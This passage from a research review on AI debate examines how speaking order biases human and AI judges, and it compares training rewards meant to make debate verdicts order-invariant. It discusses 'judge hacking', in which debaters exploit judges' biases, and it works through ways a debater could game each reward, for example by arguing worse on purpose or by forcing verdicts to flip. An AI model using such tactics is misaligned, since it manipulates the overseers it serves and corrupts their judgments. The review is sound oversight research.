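| Warning about the bias | None for anchoring, and too much correction for first impressions | Fairly consistent for anchoring | Easy to add, but unreliable |
| Training | Some confirmation bias, but not recency in the 1993 test | Many trials, most with weaknesses | No: it has to happen before the debate |
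| Showing both descriptions | Part of the framing effect | Moderate | Yes, if someone neutral writes both |
| Joint evaluation | Misjudging an option for lack of a comparison | Good for the mistake, weaker for the remedy | Sometimes: someone has to choose fair comparisons |

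## What happens when people and models judge AI debates

Most of the experiments on remedies involved audits, criminal evidence or used cars rather than AI debates. Two measures help show how speaking order affects a debate's judge. The *order gap* is the difference between how often a judge picks an answer when its side speaks first and how often the judge picks it when its side speaks second. The *flip rate* is the share of questions on which the verdict changes when the sides swap places.

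Suppose a judge sees 100 debates in both orders. If she sides with whoever speaks second in 20 of them and ignores the order in the rest, her flip rate is 20% and her order gap is 20 points in favour of the second speaker. If she instead sides with the first speaker in 10 debates and the second speaker in another 10, her flip rate is still 20%, but her order gap is zero.

### People judging debates about detective stories

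In October 2026, Liu and colleagues reported an experiment in which 369 people each judged one AI debate about a short detective story. One debater accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They took turns giving an account of the facts, an argument and a rebuttal. The judges hadn't read the story, and they earned a small bonus for identifying the culprit.

In most of the debates, Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's case in a style designed to exploit a known weakness in human judgment. That side was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The rewriting moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, with a plausible range of about 3 to 14. Liu and colleagues tried four styles, but too few people saw each one to show which worked.

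They had also kept only the slanted versions that changed the verdict of at least one of six AI models. This probably made the effect larger than it would have been with randomly chosen slanting. But training would also lead a debater to keep whatever won votes, so the selection makes the experiment more realistic in one respect.

People were poor at noticing the slant. After giving their verdicts, 55% of those who had read a slanted debate reported some bias, but so did 49% of those who had read an unslanted one. Only 30% correctly identified the slanted side. Those who did sided with it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else, but were no better at finding the culprit. Some of them may have called a side biased because they had already decided against it.

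Speaking order seemed to matter more than slanting. Judges were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the unslanted debates, the figures were 75% and 32%, though only 72 people judged those. Overall, judges picked the first speaker 61% of the time and were right about 52% of the time, barely better than chance.

This result has a serious weakness, because comparing the two speaking orders also means comparing different pairs of stories. There were only four stories, and the same side spoke first in every debate about a given story. The side accusing the culprit spoke first in the debates about a missing quarterback and a stolen necklace, and second in those about a stolen briefcase and a stolen trophy. Among the 242 people whose written explanations Liu and colleagues analysed, accuracy was 72% for the quarterback and 66% for the necklace,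 but 51% for the trophy and 29% for the briefcase.

Liu and colleagues say that their design avoids this problem because the correct side spoke first in half of the stories, but four stories are too few for that. If order had no effect and they had assigned it at random, there would still have been a one-in-six chance that the correct side spoke second in both of the two hardest stories.

There is some evidence that the stories' difficulty isn't the whole explanation. The stories come from a website where readers vote on whether each suspect is guilty. They distinguished the culprit from the innocent suspect most easily in the trophy story and least easily in the necklace story, but the debate judges did better on the necklace story. The order may have caused this difference, or the debaters may have chosen more helpful facts about the necklace. Showing each debate in both orders would separate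 these explanations.

### Judges who already know the model's answer

A judge may know which answer an AI system prefers before any debate begins. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects people who check a model's work. They gave 106 UK freelancers 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two options and a known answer. Participants estimated how likely each option was to be correct, saw an answer from GPT-4, and revised their estimates. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate.

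Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. It answered 75% of the questions correctly. Participants got 74% right, or 73% if they also received the model's suggestions about what to research. They would have done at least as well by accepting all of the model's answers without doing any research.

Their research also made them more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less in those cases. Several said they had found nothing that contradicted the model and had taken this as support for its answer.

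Finding no contradiction is some evidence that an answer is right, so a careful person could become more confident in a particular wrong answer. But her average confidence in wrong answers should fall. Suppose she starts 75% sure of each answer, and she finds a contradiction for 40% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. Her confidence should rise to 83% if she finds no contradiction and drop to 27% if she finds one, so it should average about 60% across the wrong answers. The participants' average confidence rose instead, which suggests that they gave too much weight to information that agreed with the model.

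The model gave wrong answers to only 12 of the questions, and these answers may have been unusually hard to disprove. Experts thought only 39% of the model's research suggestions for those questions would help a non-expert find the right answer.

A debate could help because the opponent has a reason to find the contradiction that the judge missed. In an earlier experiment with 192 people and a weaker model, Recchia and colleagues showed half of the participants one argument for each option, but they did not test a debate with several turns. The participants who saw the arguments got 73% right, compared with 69% for those who only chatted with the model and 75% for the model alone.

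### Models as judges

Researchers have taken precautions against order effects in AI judges. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) staged debates over questions with known answers about science-fiction stories. Their AI judges ruled on each debate twice, with the debaters' positions swapped the second time. Swapping gives both sides the same advantage from position, but the two verdicts can still conflict.

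Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured how often such conflicts happen in legal cases. They used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the human judges had disagreed, so there was no agreed answer. An AI advocate wrote one argument for each party, without rebuttals, and an AI judge picked a winner. They then swapped the order of the parties and their arguments and asked the AI judge again. They added this test in an extended version, after first releasing the paper in April 2026.

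They tested 20 judges, counting each setting of a model separately. Flip rates ranged from 11% to 58%. The table shows five of these judges, with order gaps calculated from how often each judge picked the party presented first.

| Judge | Flip rate | Order gap |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 3 points towards the first party |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 17% | 2 points towards the first party |
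| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger thinking budget | 18% | 13 points towards the second party |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 35% | 29 points towards the second party |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 58% | 3 points towards the first party |

Almost all of Mistral Small's reversals favoured whichever party came second. GPT-5-nano had almost no order gap, yet it changed its verdict more often than the 50% expected from coin tosses. A developer who looked only for a consistent preference for one position would have missed this inconsistency. Suttle and Lillis found a statistically significant preference for the first party in three of the 20 judges and for the second party in five.

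Like people, models don't always answer a question the same way twice. To measure this, Suttle and Lillis had each model decide the cases repeatedly without any arguments. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the larger thinking budget, gave its usual answer 97% of the time. Two of its runs would therefore disagree in at most 2 × 0.97 × 0.03, or about 6%, of cases, so chance can't account for most of its 18% flip rate.

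Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer 92% of the time, so two runs could disagree in up to 15% of cases, and its 11% flip rate could be entirely noise. A better check would repeat each case with the arguments in the same order, since seeing arguments may make a model more or less stable.

Evenly matched debates may also produce more reversals. Suttle and Lillis tested order using the two advocates who differed most in persuasiveness, and a much stronger argument should usually win from either position. The two sides in an AI debate are often copies of the same model, so they may be more evenly matched.

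The verdicts of the six AI models that screened Liu and colleagues' debates can be roughly compared with people's. The models were right 43% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 63% when it spoke second, the opposite of the human pattern. On the same debates, people picked the first speaker 61% of the time, while the models picked the second speaker 60% of the time. Liu and colleagues published the models' verdicts but did not make this comparison.

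The models judged the same four stories in the same fixed orders, so this doesn't prove that order affects people and models in opposite ways. Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the first speaker in all 34 debates about the quarterback and the briefcase, but the second speaker in 30 of the 34 about the necklace and the trophy. It was probably responding to the stories more than to the order. Like the website's readers, the models as a group did best on the trophy and worst on the necklace, so differences in difficulty could explain much of their result.

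### Models that debate each other

In some systems, several models discuss a question and reach a joint answer without a separate judge. Each model can then influence both what the others write and the final decision.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, tested this with 1,000 everyday moral dilemmas from Reddit, in which people described a conflict and asked whether they were at fault. The researchers chose the posts on which commenters disagreed most. Models gave a verdict with reasons, then debated for up to four rounds, stopping if they agreed. In some debates the models all answered at once in each round, and in others they took turns.

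When the models answered simultaneously, GPT-4.1 revised its first verdict in only 3.1% of debates with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.6% of debates with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Claude and Gemini revised theirs in 28% to 41% of debates, depending on the opponent.

How often GPT-4.1 and Claude agreed in the first round depended on which model answered first. They agreed in 66% of debates when they answered simultaneously, nearly 90% when Claude went first, and about 40% when GPT-4.1 did. So GPT-4.1 tended to follow Claude's verdict, while Claude was less likely to agree with GPT-4.1 after seeing its answer.

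Sachdeva and van Nuenen also used a statistical model to separate the effect of seeing another verdict in the same round from each model's general preferences. Each verdict GPT-4.1 saw multiplied its odds of giving the same one by 9.2. If GPT-4.1 had a 20% chance of blaming the writer, seeing one other model do so first would raise this to about 70%. The multiplier was 5.2 for Gemini and close to 1 for Claude. In a later test, seeing another model's verdict roughly halved DeepSeek-V3.2's odds of giving the same one.

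These dilemmas have no answer key, so following another model isn't necessarily a mistake, and GPT-4.1 might have learned something from Claude's reasons. But the quality of those reasons probably wasn't the main influence, because GPT-4.1 almost never changed its verdict when it saw them after giving its own answer.

The first speaker also has an advantage on questions with known answers. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) grouped one stronger model with two copies of a weaker one. The groups answered 798 multiple-choice questions, mostly in science and mathematics. The models took turns for four rounds, and the majority's last answer counted as the group's.

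Xu and colleagues looked at questions on which the stronger and weaker models gave different answers when asked alone and on which the group then chose one of those answers. The group chose the stronger model's answer 79.8% of the time when that model spoke first and 58.8% when it spoke last. Accuracy fell much less, from 68.8% to 66.4%.

These disagreements made up about 45% of the questions, so a 21-point shift in influence changed which answer won on roughly 9 questions in 100. Accuracy fell by only about 2 points because sometimes both answers were wrong or the weaker model was right.

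Telling the stronger model to be less agreeable raised its influence by 9.6 points and the group's accuracy by 1.6 points, recovering some of what it lost by speaking last. When Xu and colleagues also made the weaker models more agreeable, the stronger model gained more influence, but the group was less accurate than when they had changed only the stronger model. This suggests the weaker models had been contributing useful objections.

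A longer discussion might give models time to recover from an early influence. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025) had models play a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral American in debates on political topics. Each debate had ten rounds between opening and closing statements. Another model scored the speakers' attitudes, and the researchers tried all six speaking orders.

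Speaking order had a statistically significant effect on average attitudes in debates about abortion, climate change and gun violence. In the early rounds, all three speakers leaned further right when the Republican went first and further left when the Democrat did. By the closing statements, their attitudes tended to be the same whichever speaker had opened.

This is the most encouraging result here for the single-verdict view, because the effect of order faded without anyone trying to remove it. But the underlying model's political leaning may have brought every debate back towards the same position. Bandaru and colleagues found that the speakers playing Republicans usually moved towards the Democrats' position, while those playing Democrats stayed close to where they started.

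### How people and models compare

| Experiment | Who decided | Questions | Who gained from the order | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 369 people | Known answers | First speaker | Right 63% of the time with the correct side first, 41% with it second, but mixed up with story |
| Liu and colleagues | Six AI models | Known answers | Second speaker | Right 43% and 63% of the time, with the same problem |
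| Suttle and Lillis | 20 AI judges | Legal questions without agreed answers | Depended on the judge | Flip rates from 11% to 58% |
| Sachdeva and van Nuenen | Models debating each other | Moral questions | First speaker, if GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.0 Flash answered next | Odds of agreement multiplied by 9.2 or 5.2 |
| Xu and colleagues | Models debating each other | Known answers | First speaker | The stronger model won 80% of disagreements when first, 59% when last |
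| Bandaru and colleagues | Models debating each other | Political questions | First partisan speaker | Clear in early rounds, gone by the end |

The first speaker usually had an advantage when models debated each other, but models that only judged showed no such pattern, possibly because a judge reads finished arguments, whereas a model in a discussion also writes in response to what came before. Xu and colleagues cite 2026 experiments in which Zhang and others rearranged views that models had written independently and found that later views had more influence. Speaking first may therefore help by shaping the discussion, while speaking last may help because the argument is the most recent in the reader's context.

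Both influences could operate in AI debate. Suppose the debater defending the driving charge speaks first and describes it as a health measure. The opponent may then spend its turns arguing about asthma and say little about the cleaner who has no bus home. Presenting the finished statements in the opposite order wouldn't undo this, because the opponent wrote its statements in reply to the first speaker. A full test would also have to rerun the debate with the other side opening.

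The human result is harder to interpret. A first-speaker advantage would fit the older finding that people who judge once, after hearing a short and simple case, tend to show primacy. But four stories are too few to establish the direction or size of an order effect, or whether people are more sensitive to order than models are.

The type of question also limits the comparison. When a question has one right answer, the flip rate sets a minimum for the average error rate. The people in Liu and colleagues' and Recchia and colleagues' experiments answered questions with known answers, while the moral and political experiments involved only models. So none of these experiments shows what would happen if the resident judged an AI debate about the charge.

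Many of the models are also old. Bandaru and colleagues relied mainly on Llama 3.2, and Sachdeva and van Nuenen describe their three main models as already outdated. Suttle and Lillis tested newer models and found flip rates of 11% to 18% for the larger closed ones, compared with 22% to 58% for the small ones. This is some reason to expect more stable verdicts from today's models, but today's debaters are also more capable and may be better at exploiting any remaining sensitivity to order.

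## How to define a training target that does not depend on order

A developer who suspects that a judge is sensitive to order can show her each debate in more than one order and combine her verdicts. The aim is an *order-invariant target*, a training target that stays the same when the arguments come in another permissible order. The developer has to choose what to reorder and how to combine conflicting verdicts.

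### What to reorder

The easiest check is to show the judge the same finished texts in a different order. This works best when both debaters write each round without seeing what the other writes in that round. Carro and colleagues used this simultaneous format for some of their debates on moral and opinion questions, and swapped the arguments to get another verdict. They couldn't do this when the debaters took turns, because the second debater was responding to the first, so the swapped exchange would have made no sense.

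As in the earlier example of a public meeting, rebuttals rule out most orders because each must follow the claim it answers. Two claims and their rebuttals can come in 24 orders, but only six meet this condition. If the speakers must also alternate strictly, only two remain. In both, each side makes its claim before either side rebuts the other's, and the two orders differ only in which side opens.

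A more thorough check is to rerun the debate with the other side opening, since whoever opens influences what both sides talk about. Carro and colleagues alternated the opening speaker in their turn-taking debates. Reruns take more resources, and a developer would need several debates in each order because any two will differ partly by chance.

The most demanding check is to approach the same question through different considerations. One debate about the driving charge might start from asthma and another from the cleaner's journey home. Of the three checks, this one is closest to the resident's two possible years of reflection. Swapping which speaker opens doesn't test the same thing, because both debates could still be about asthma. A target could pass the two less demanding checks and still depend on which considerations came up.

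### Four rewards

Suppose the judge votes many times in each order. Let *a* be the share of votes an answer gets when its side speaks first, and *b* its share when its side speaks second. The order gap for that question is *a* − *b*, and the verdict flips if most votes support the answer in one order and reject it in the other.

Suppose debaters argue two questions. One is whether the city should introduce a £10 charge, and the debater arguing yes gets 70% of the votes when it speaks first and 45% when it speaks second. The other is whether night workers should be exempt, and the debater arguing yes gets 59% when it speaks first and 56% when it speaks second. The average across the two orders is 57.5% for both questions. The table gives the reward, out of 100, for the debater arguing yes.

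| Reward | Rule | Charge (70%, 45%) | Exemption (59%, 56%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | (*a* + *b*) / 2 | 57.5 | 57.5 |
| Worst order | The smaller of *a* and *b* | 45 | 56 |
| Average minus a penalty | Average − 0.2 × size of the gap | 52.5 | 56.9 |
| Abstention | 100 for a majority in both orders, 0 for a majority in neither, 50 each if the verdict flips | 50 | 100 |

**The average** cancels any fixed bonus for speaking first or last, but it treats the two questions alike. It also still rewards debaters for exploiting order. A trick that gains a debater 20 points when it speaks last, and nothing when it speaks first, adds 10 to its reward. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* uses the term *judge hacking* for AI systems learning to exploit the judge's biases, and this would be an example.

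**The worst-order reward** rewards a debater only for improving in the order where it does worse. On the charge, raising the 70% vote share to 90% would add nothing. This encourages arguments that work in either position, but a trick that works only in second place would still increase the reward until the 45% reached 70%. Chance variation in the votes also lowers the score. With eight votes in each order, an answer whose true vote share is 57.5% in both would score only about 48% on average, because the rule always uses the lower of the two results.

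The effect of penalizing the gap between the two orders depends on the penalty's weight. A weight of 0.5 gives the worst-order reward, since the average of two numbers minus half their difference is the smaller number. Above 0.5, a debater can gain by arguing badly in its better order. At a weight of 1, for example, the debater defending the charge would get 57.5 − 25 = 32.5. If it deliberately argued worse when speaking first, so that its score in that order fell from 70% to 45%, the gap would vanish and its reward would rise to 45.

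**Abstention** treats a flipped verdict as a tie, so a debater that is losing in both orders can gain by making the verdict flip. The debater arguing against the exemption gets 41% of the votes when it speaks last and 44% when it speaks first, so its reward is 0. If a surprise that worked only in the closing statement lifted the 41% above half, its reward would rise to 50. Giving both sides 0 for a flip would remove this incentive, but the debate would no longer be zero-sum.

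Researchers already use abstention to filter the verdicts of AI judges. *Rehearse* (2026) describes a judge that predicts which of two changes to an AI experiment will work. Its verdict counts only if it is the same in both orders. This cut the variation between runs from 5.1 percentage points to 1.7, but left the order-sensitive pairs without a verdict. *SCOPE* (2026) averages the judge's preferences over both orders and abstains when the result is too uncertain, which guarantees an error rate among accepted verdicts below a chosen limit. The guarantee holds only if new questions resemble the ones used to set the threshold for abstaining, and setting that threshold requires questions with known answers.

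### Why the penalty should fall on the judge

The worst-order reward and the gap penalty also make the debate no longer zero-sum. On the charge, the opponent gets the remaining 30% and 55% of the votes, so its worst-order reward is 30. Together the debaters get 75, whereas on the exemption they get 56 + 41 = 97. Each total falls short of 100 by the size of the order gap, so both sides can gain if the gap shrinks. They might shrink it by explaining their arguments more clearly, but they might also both avoid any argument that would move the judge. Irving and colleagues' case for debate relies on a zero-sum game, in which neither side gains by going easy on the other.

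A developer could restore the zero-sum game by giving each debater its own reward minus its opponent's. On the charge, the supporter would then get 45 − 30 = 15. The plain average gives the same result, 57.5 − 42.5 = 15, because subtracting one reward from the other cancels any penalty that falls equally on both debaters. A developer who wants to keep the game zero-sum could therefore reward debaters on the average and train the judge to be less sensitive to order.

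Evasive answers are a problem whoever bears the penalty. In the original debate game, each debater states its own answer. If the supporter of the charge answered that the city should balance health against fairness, most judges would agree whatever the order of the arguments. All four rewards would be higher for this answer than for a specific one that judges find harder to accept, and the gap would be wider for the three that take account of order. To prevent this, the developer can write the options in advance, such as introducing a £10 charge next April or not introducing one. The debaters could still argue vaguely, but they could no longer win with an answer that didn't commit the council to anything.

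### What a flip rate shows about errors

Suppose each question has one right answer, and the judge sees each debate in two orders. When her verdict flips, at least one of her two verdicts must be wrong. If she flips on a share *f* of the questions and is wrong about a share *w* of the others, then

average error ≥ *f*/2 + (1 − *f*)*w*

and since *w* can't be below zero, her average error is at least *f*/2. A judge who flips on 20% of questions is wrong at least 10% of the time. A developer can work this out without an answer key, as long as a right answer exists.

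The true error can be much higher. *Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) tested four small AI judges on 534 pairs of answers for which the better answer was known. Qwen3-8B flipped on 37% of the pairs when the answers were swapped, so its error rate was at least 19%. When the judges didn't flip, they were right only 60% to 69% of the time. If Qwen3-8B was wrong on 31% to 40% of the pairs where it didn't flip, its total error was between about 38% and 44%, and swapping the answers revealed less than half of it.

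Some flips are noise. If the judge votes once in each order on the exemption, her two votes will disagree 0.59 × 0.44 + 0.41 × 0.56 = 49% of the time, although order hardly affects her. On the charge they will disagree 52% of the time. To separate order from chance, the developer needs repeated votes in the same order. On the charge, two such votes disagree 42% of the time when the supporter speaks first and 49.5% when it speaks second, or 45.75% on average. Subtracting this from 52% leaves 6.25%, which is the square of the 25-point gap (0.25² = 0.0625). This is true in general:

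[*a*(1 − *b*) + *b*(1 − *a*)] − [*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] = (*a* − *b*)²

On the exemption, the same subtraction leaves only 0.09%. Without the repeated votes, the two questions would have looked almost equally sensitive to order.

*Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) made this comparison for AI judges of edited images. One judge reversed 60.9% of its verdicts when the images switched places, but only 10.5% when it got the same request again, so noise explains little of its inconsistency. Shaik and colleagues removed randomness by making each judge always produce its most likely next word. Repeating 100 pairs in the same order changed no verdicts, while reversing the order within each pair changed between 19 and 47. Removing randomness makes it easy to attribute the flips to order, but it can also exaggerate the effect of order. If a judge gave one answer a 51% probability in one order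 and 49% in the other, its verdict would always flip, even though order had changed the probability by only two points.

Judging everything twice also doubles the computation. Shaik and colleagues found that a simple statistical model could partly predict flips from the judge's internal activity just before its first verdict. Given one pair that flipped and one that didn't, the model rated the flipped pair as more likely to flip 62% to 85% of the time, depending on the judge. A developer could use these predictions to decide which debates to repeat, but the researchers didn't test how much computation this would save, and the method requires access to the judge's internals.

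A judge with a flip rate of zero can still be wrong. A judge who opposes every new charge never flips, so the *f*/2 lower bound on her error rate is zero. In Carro and colleagues' turn-taking debates, the AI judge tended to choose the same side of a question whichever models were debating, with an average agreement of 86%. The researchers took this as a sign that the judge's prior beliefs substantially influenced its verdicts.

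The bound fails if no single answer is right. If the resident could reasonably support or oppose the charge, her conflicting verdicts might contain no mistake. And if the right conclusion is that the question is undetermined, she is wrong whenever she declares a winner, whether she flips or not. Suttle and Lillis tested AI judges on disputed appeals. The judges' flip rates would imply minimum error rates of 5.5% to 29% if each appeal had one right answer, but Suttle and Lillis say that either answer to such a question may be defensible. The flips still show that a party could win or lose because of where its argument appeared, which is unfair even if both outcomes are legally sound.

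### Training judges to be consistent

The usual way to train an AI judge by trial and error is to reward it for picking the answer known to be better, as *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) explains. Since 2025, several research teams have added incentives to give the same verdict whichever answer comes first.

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of rewarding a judge trained on both orders of each pair. One rewarded each correct verdict separately, and the other rewarded the judge only when it was right in both orders. On a test of answers with checkable correctness, the stricter reward cut the flip rate from 36.8% to 28.7% and raised the share of pairs the judge got right in both orders from 39.1% to 43.9%. Accuracy barely changed, going from 59.2% to 58.4% in one order and from 58.4% to 58.2% in the other.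 The share of pairs it got wrong in both orders rose from about 24% to 27%, so some of the verdicts that stopped flipping had settled on the wrong answer.

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *J4R*, linked the two orders more directly. For each pair of answers, their judge made 32 attempts, 16 in each order. Training reinforced attempts that did better than the average for their own order and the average for both orders together. On a benchmark of difficult reasoning questions, this raised the share of consistent verdicts from 68.9% to 81.1%, and the share correct in both orders from 49.1% to 56.9%. Training on copies of the data in both orders, without linking them, raised these figures only to 77.7% and 51.7%, and took twice as long.

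The gain looks smaller when we count individual verdicts. Each flipped pair contains one right verdict, so the judge's average accuracy over both orders rose only from about 65% to 66%. The share of pairs that were wrong in both orders rose from about 20% to 24%. The greater consistency is still useful because debaters have less to gain from their place in the order. But reporting only the share of pairs that were right in both orders would make the judge's accuracy seem to have improved much more than it did.

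Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, used a reward that resembles the average minus a penalty. A judge gains a point for a correct verdict and loses one for a wrong verdict. It also gains or loses a weighted amount depending on whether its verdicts agree across orders. On a benchmark of chatbot answers, raising the weight from 0.5 to 2 increased consistency from 86.4% to 88.6% but lowered accuracy from 78.0% to 76.5%.

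Their judge was also less consistent when they changed the order in a way it had not seen in training. In training, each answer's label and position changed together. On the difficult reasoning benchmark, the judge gave the same verdict for 58.3% of pairs under this combined swap, but for only 45.5% when the answers changed places and kept their labels. A judge that has learned to ignore one kind of swap may therefore still be sensitive to another, and a debate allows many more kinds of reordering.

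Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a judge that scores one answer at a time, so the order of the two answers can't affect it. On the checkable test, it gave tied scores to 9.4% of pairs and scored the right answer higher in 53.8%. This is a strong result for comparing finished answers. But a judge who read the doctor's case and the shopkeeper's case separately would miss their replies to each other, which are the reason for holding a debate. The order of points within each case could still influence her.

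Consistency can be the wrong goal when two answers are close. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that most inconsistency comes from pairs of similar quality, and that a well-calibrated judge is often inconsistent. It cites research that found people also tend to disagree about such pairs. Training a judge to always be consistent could teach it to choose firmly when it has no good reason to prefer either answer. Suttle and Lillis likewise warn that a judge who never changes her view in response to a compelling argument is as bad as one who always agrees with the latest argument.

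The problem is worse on value questions because these training methods need to know which answer is better. Without that information, only the reward for consistency remains, and a judge could earn the full reward by always voting against change. For ordinary chatbot requests, Whitehouse and colleagues created labels by having a model alter each request and answer the altered version, then treating that answer as the worse response to the original request. This teaches a judge to notice when an answer doesn't fit the request, but not how to weigh asthma against a cleaner's journey home, since good cases for and against the charge both answer the question.

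There is also some evidence that training on factual problems can harm other judgments. Xu, Zhou and colleagues trained their judges on mathematics and logic. On a test of helpfulness and safety, their main judge's score fell from 83.3% to 77.8%, but a second judge that started from a weaker model improved from 72.4% to 76.5%.

### Debates that tolerate a few unknown errors

Swapping the order of the arguments can't reveal an error that is the same in both orders. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (May 2025), Geoffrey Irving proposes a way to tolerate such errors without finding them. He assumes that people answer at most a small fraction *ε* of questions wrongly, and that nobody knows which ones.

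In his protocol, Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to show that it isn't. The debate breaks the statement into smaller questions and puts some of them to a person. Bob has a rule for rejecting the person's answers, and may replace any answer that the rule covers. The rule may cover at most a fraction *ε* of questions. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that would survive errors on any such fraction.

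Suppose *ε* is 1%, and Alice argues that the charge will reduce asthma. If her whole case depends on how people read hospital charts, and questions about charts make up 0.7% of all questions, Bob can replace those answers and win. If either hospital charts or traffic counts would be enough to prove her claim, and questions about traffic counts make up another 0.6%, he can't replace both sets of answers, so she wins. The protocol therefore rewards her for supporting a claim in several independent ways.

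Bob's rule would be far too long to write down, so Irving suggests using a saved copy of Bob, called Cliff, to decide which answers to reject. Cliff returns to the same saved state before every question, which keeps him consistent. The developer uses a sample to check that Cliff doesn't reject too many. Irving notes that Cliff might have to work out a great deal in advance, and he is less sure what happens when the debaters' computing power is limited.

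The fraction also depends on which questions the developer counts. People might answer 99% of everyday questions correctly, while trained debaters might steer them towards the other 1%. The developer knows which questions come up in trained debates and could count those instead, but would still have to assume that people answer nearly all of them correctly.

Wei Dai, the reader who asked how anyone could check this fraction without known answers, also offered an analogy that replaces the person with an oracle that knows whether any given computer program will eventually stop. In a debate about one program, the relevant questions are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs, so Bob could replace every useful answer. Alice would then lose even when she was right, unless she could prove her claim without the oracle.

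Irving's reply about using more expert teams works only if the developer knows which questions to sample, which he called hard. His other reply was to raise *ε* until the system stopped making progress on its task, then lower it slightly. He admitted that this "isn't amazing." It finds how much error the developer can guard against while the system still makes progress, but people may make more error than that. He didn't respond to the analogy.

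The analogy is especially worrying for the driving charge. Questions about how an asthma attack compares with a cleaner's lost journey home are a tiny fraction of those people answer. If Bob could replace all the answers to them, Alice could never establish that the charge was justified, nor, if the roles were reversed, could her opponent establish that it wasn't, so the protocol would work much like abstention.

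Swapping orders partly answers Dai on factual questions. Suppose a judge's majority verdict flips on 20% of a representative sample when the order is swapped. By the *f*/2 bound, at least 10% of her verdicts are wrong, so a protocol that tolerates only 1% is inadequate. The developer can learn this without knowing any of the correct answers. But swapping can show only that *ε* is too low, not that it is high enough, because it can't measure how many errors the two orders share. For example, if a picture of a child fighting for breath sways the judge equally whichever side goes first, swapping won't show whether it swayed her too much.

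Agreement between the two orders is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because both verdicts come from one judge reading the same texts and depend on her knowledge, her biases and the debaters' choice of topics. Bowkis and colleagues warn that debate and similar methods have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that may share the same errors. Different judges, or debates that start from different considerations, would provide a more independent check.

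### Tests on value questions

Most of this research concerns questions with known answers or labelled preferences, as the table shows.

| Proposal | Closest test | Status on value questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average over orders | Khan and colleagues on reading questions, Carro and colleagues on moral and opinion questions | Used to measure debates, untested for training |
| Worst-order reward for debaters | Whitehouse and colleagues' both-orders reward, for a judge | Untested |
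| Average minus a penalty | Zheng and colleagues' consistency reward, for a judge | Untested |
| Abstention when verdicts flip | *Rehearse*, for predicting research results | Untested for training |
| Consistency training for judges | Reasoning questions and chatbot answers | Untested on moral or policy debates |
| Irving's error-robust protocol | Theoretical argument only | Untested |

Researchers could test the rewards on questions like the driving charge without knowing the right answers. They could train separate pairs of debaters on each reward, then have new judges read the debates in both orders and vote several times in each. Other readers, who didn't know which reward the debaters trained on, could mark evasive arguments and list important considerations that both sides left out. If a reward reduced the order gap but increased omissions, the debaters might have learned to avoid the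 arguments that the judges' verdicts depended on.
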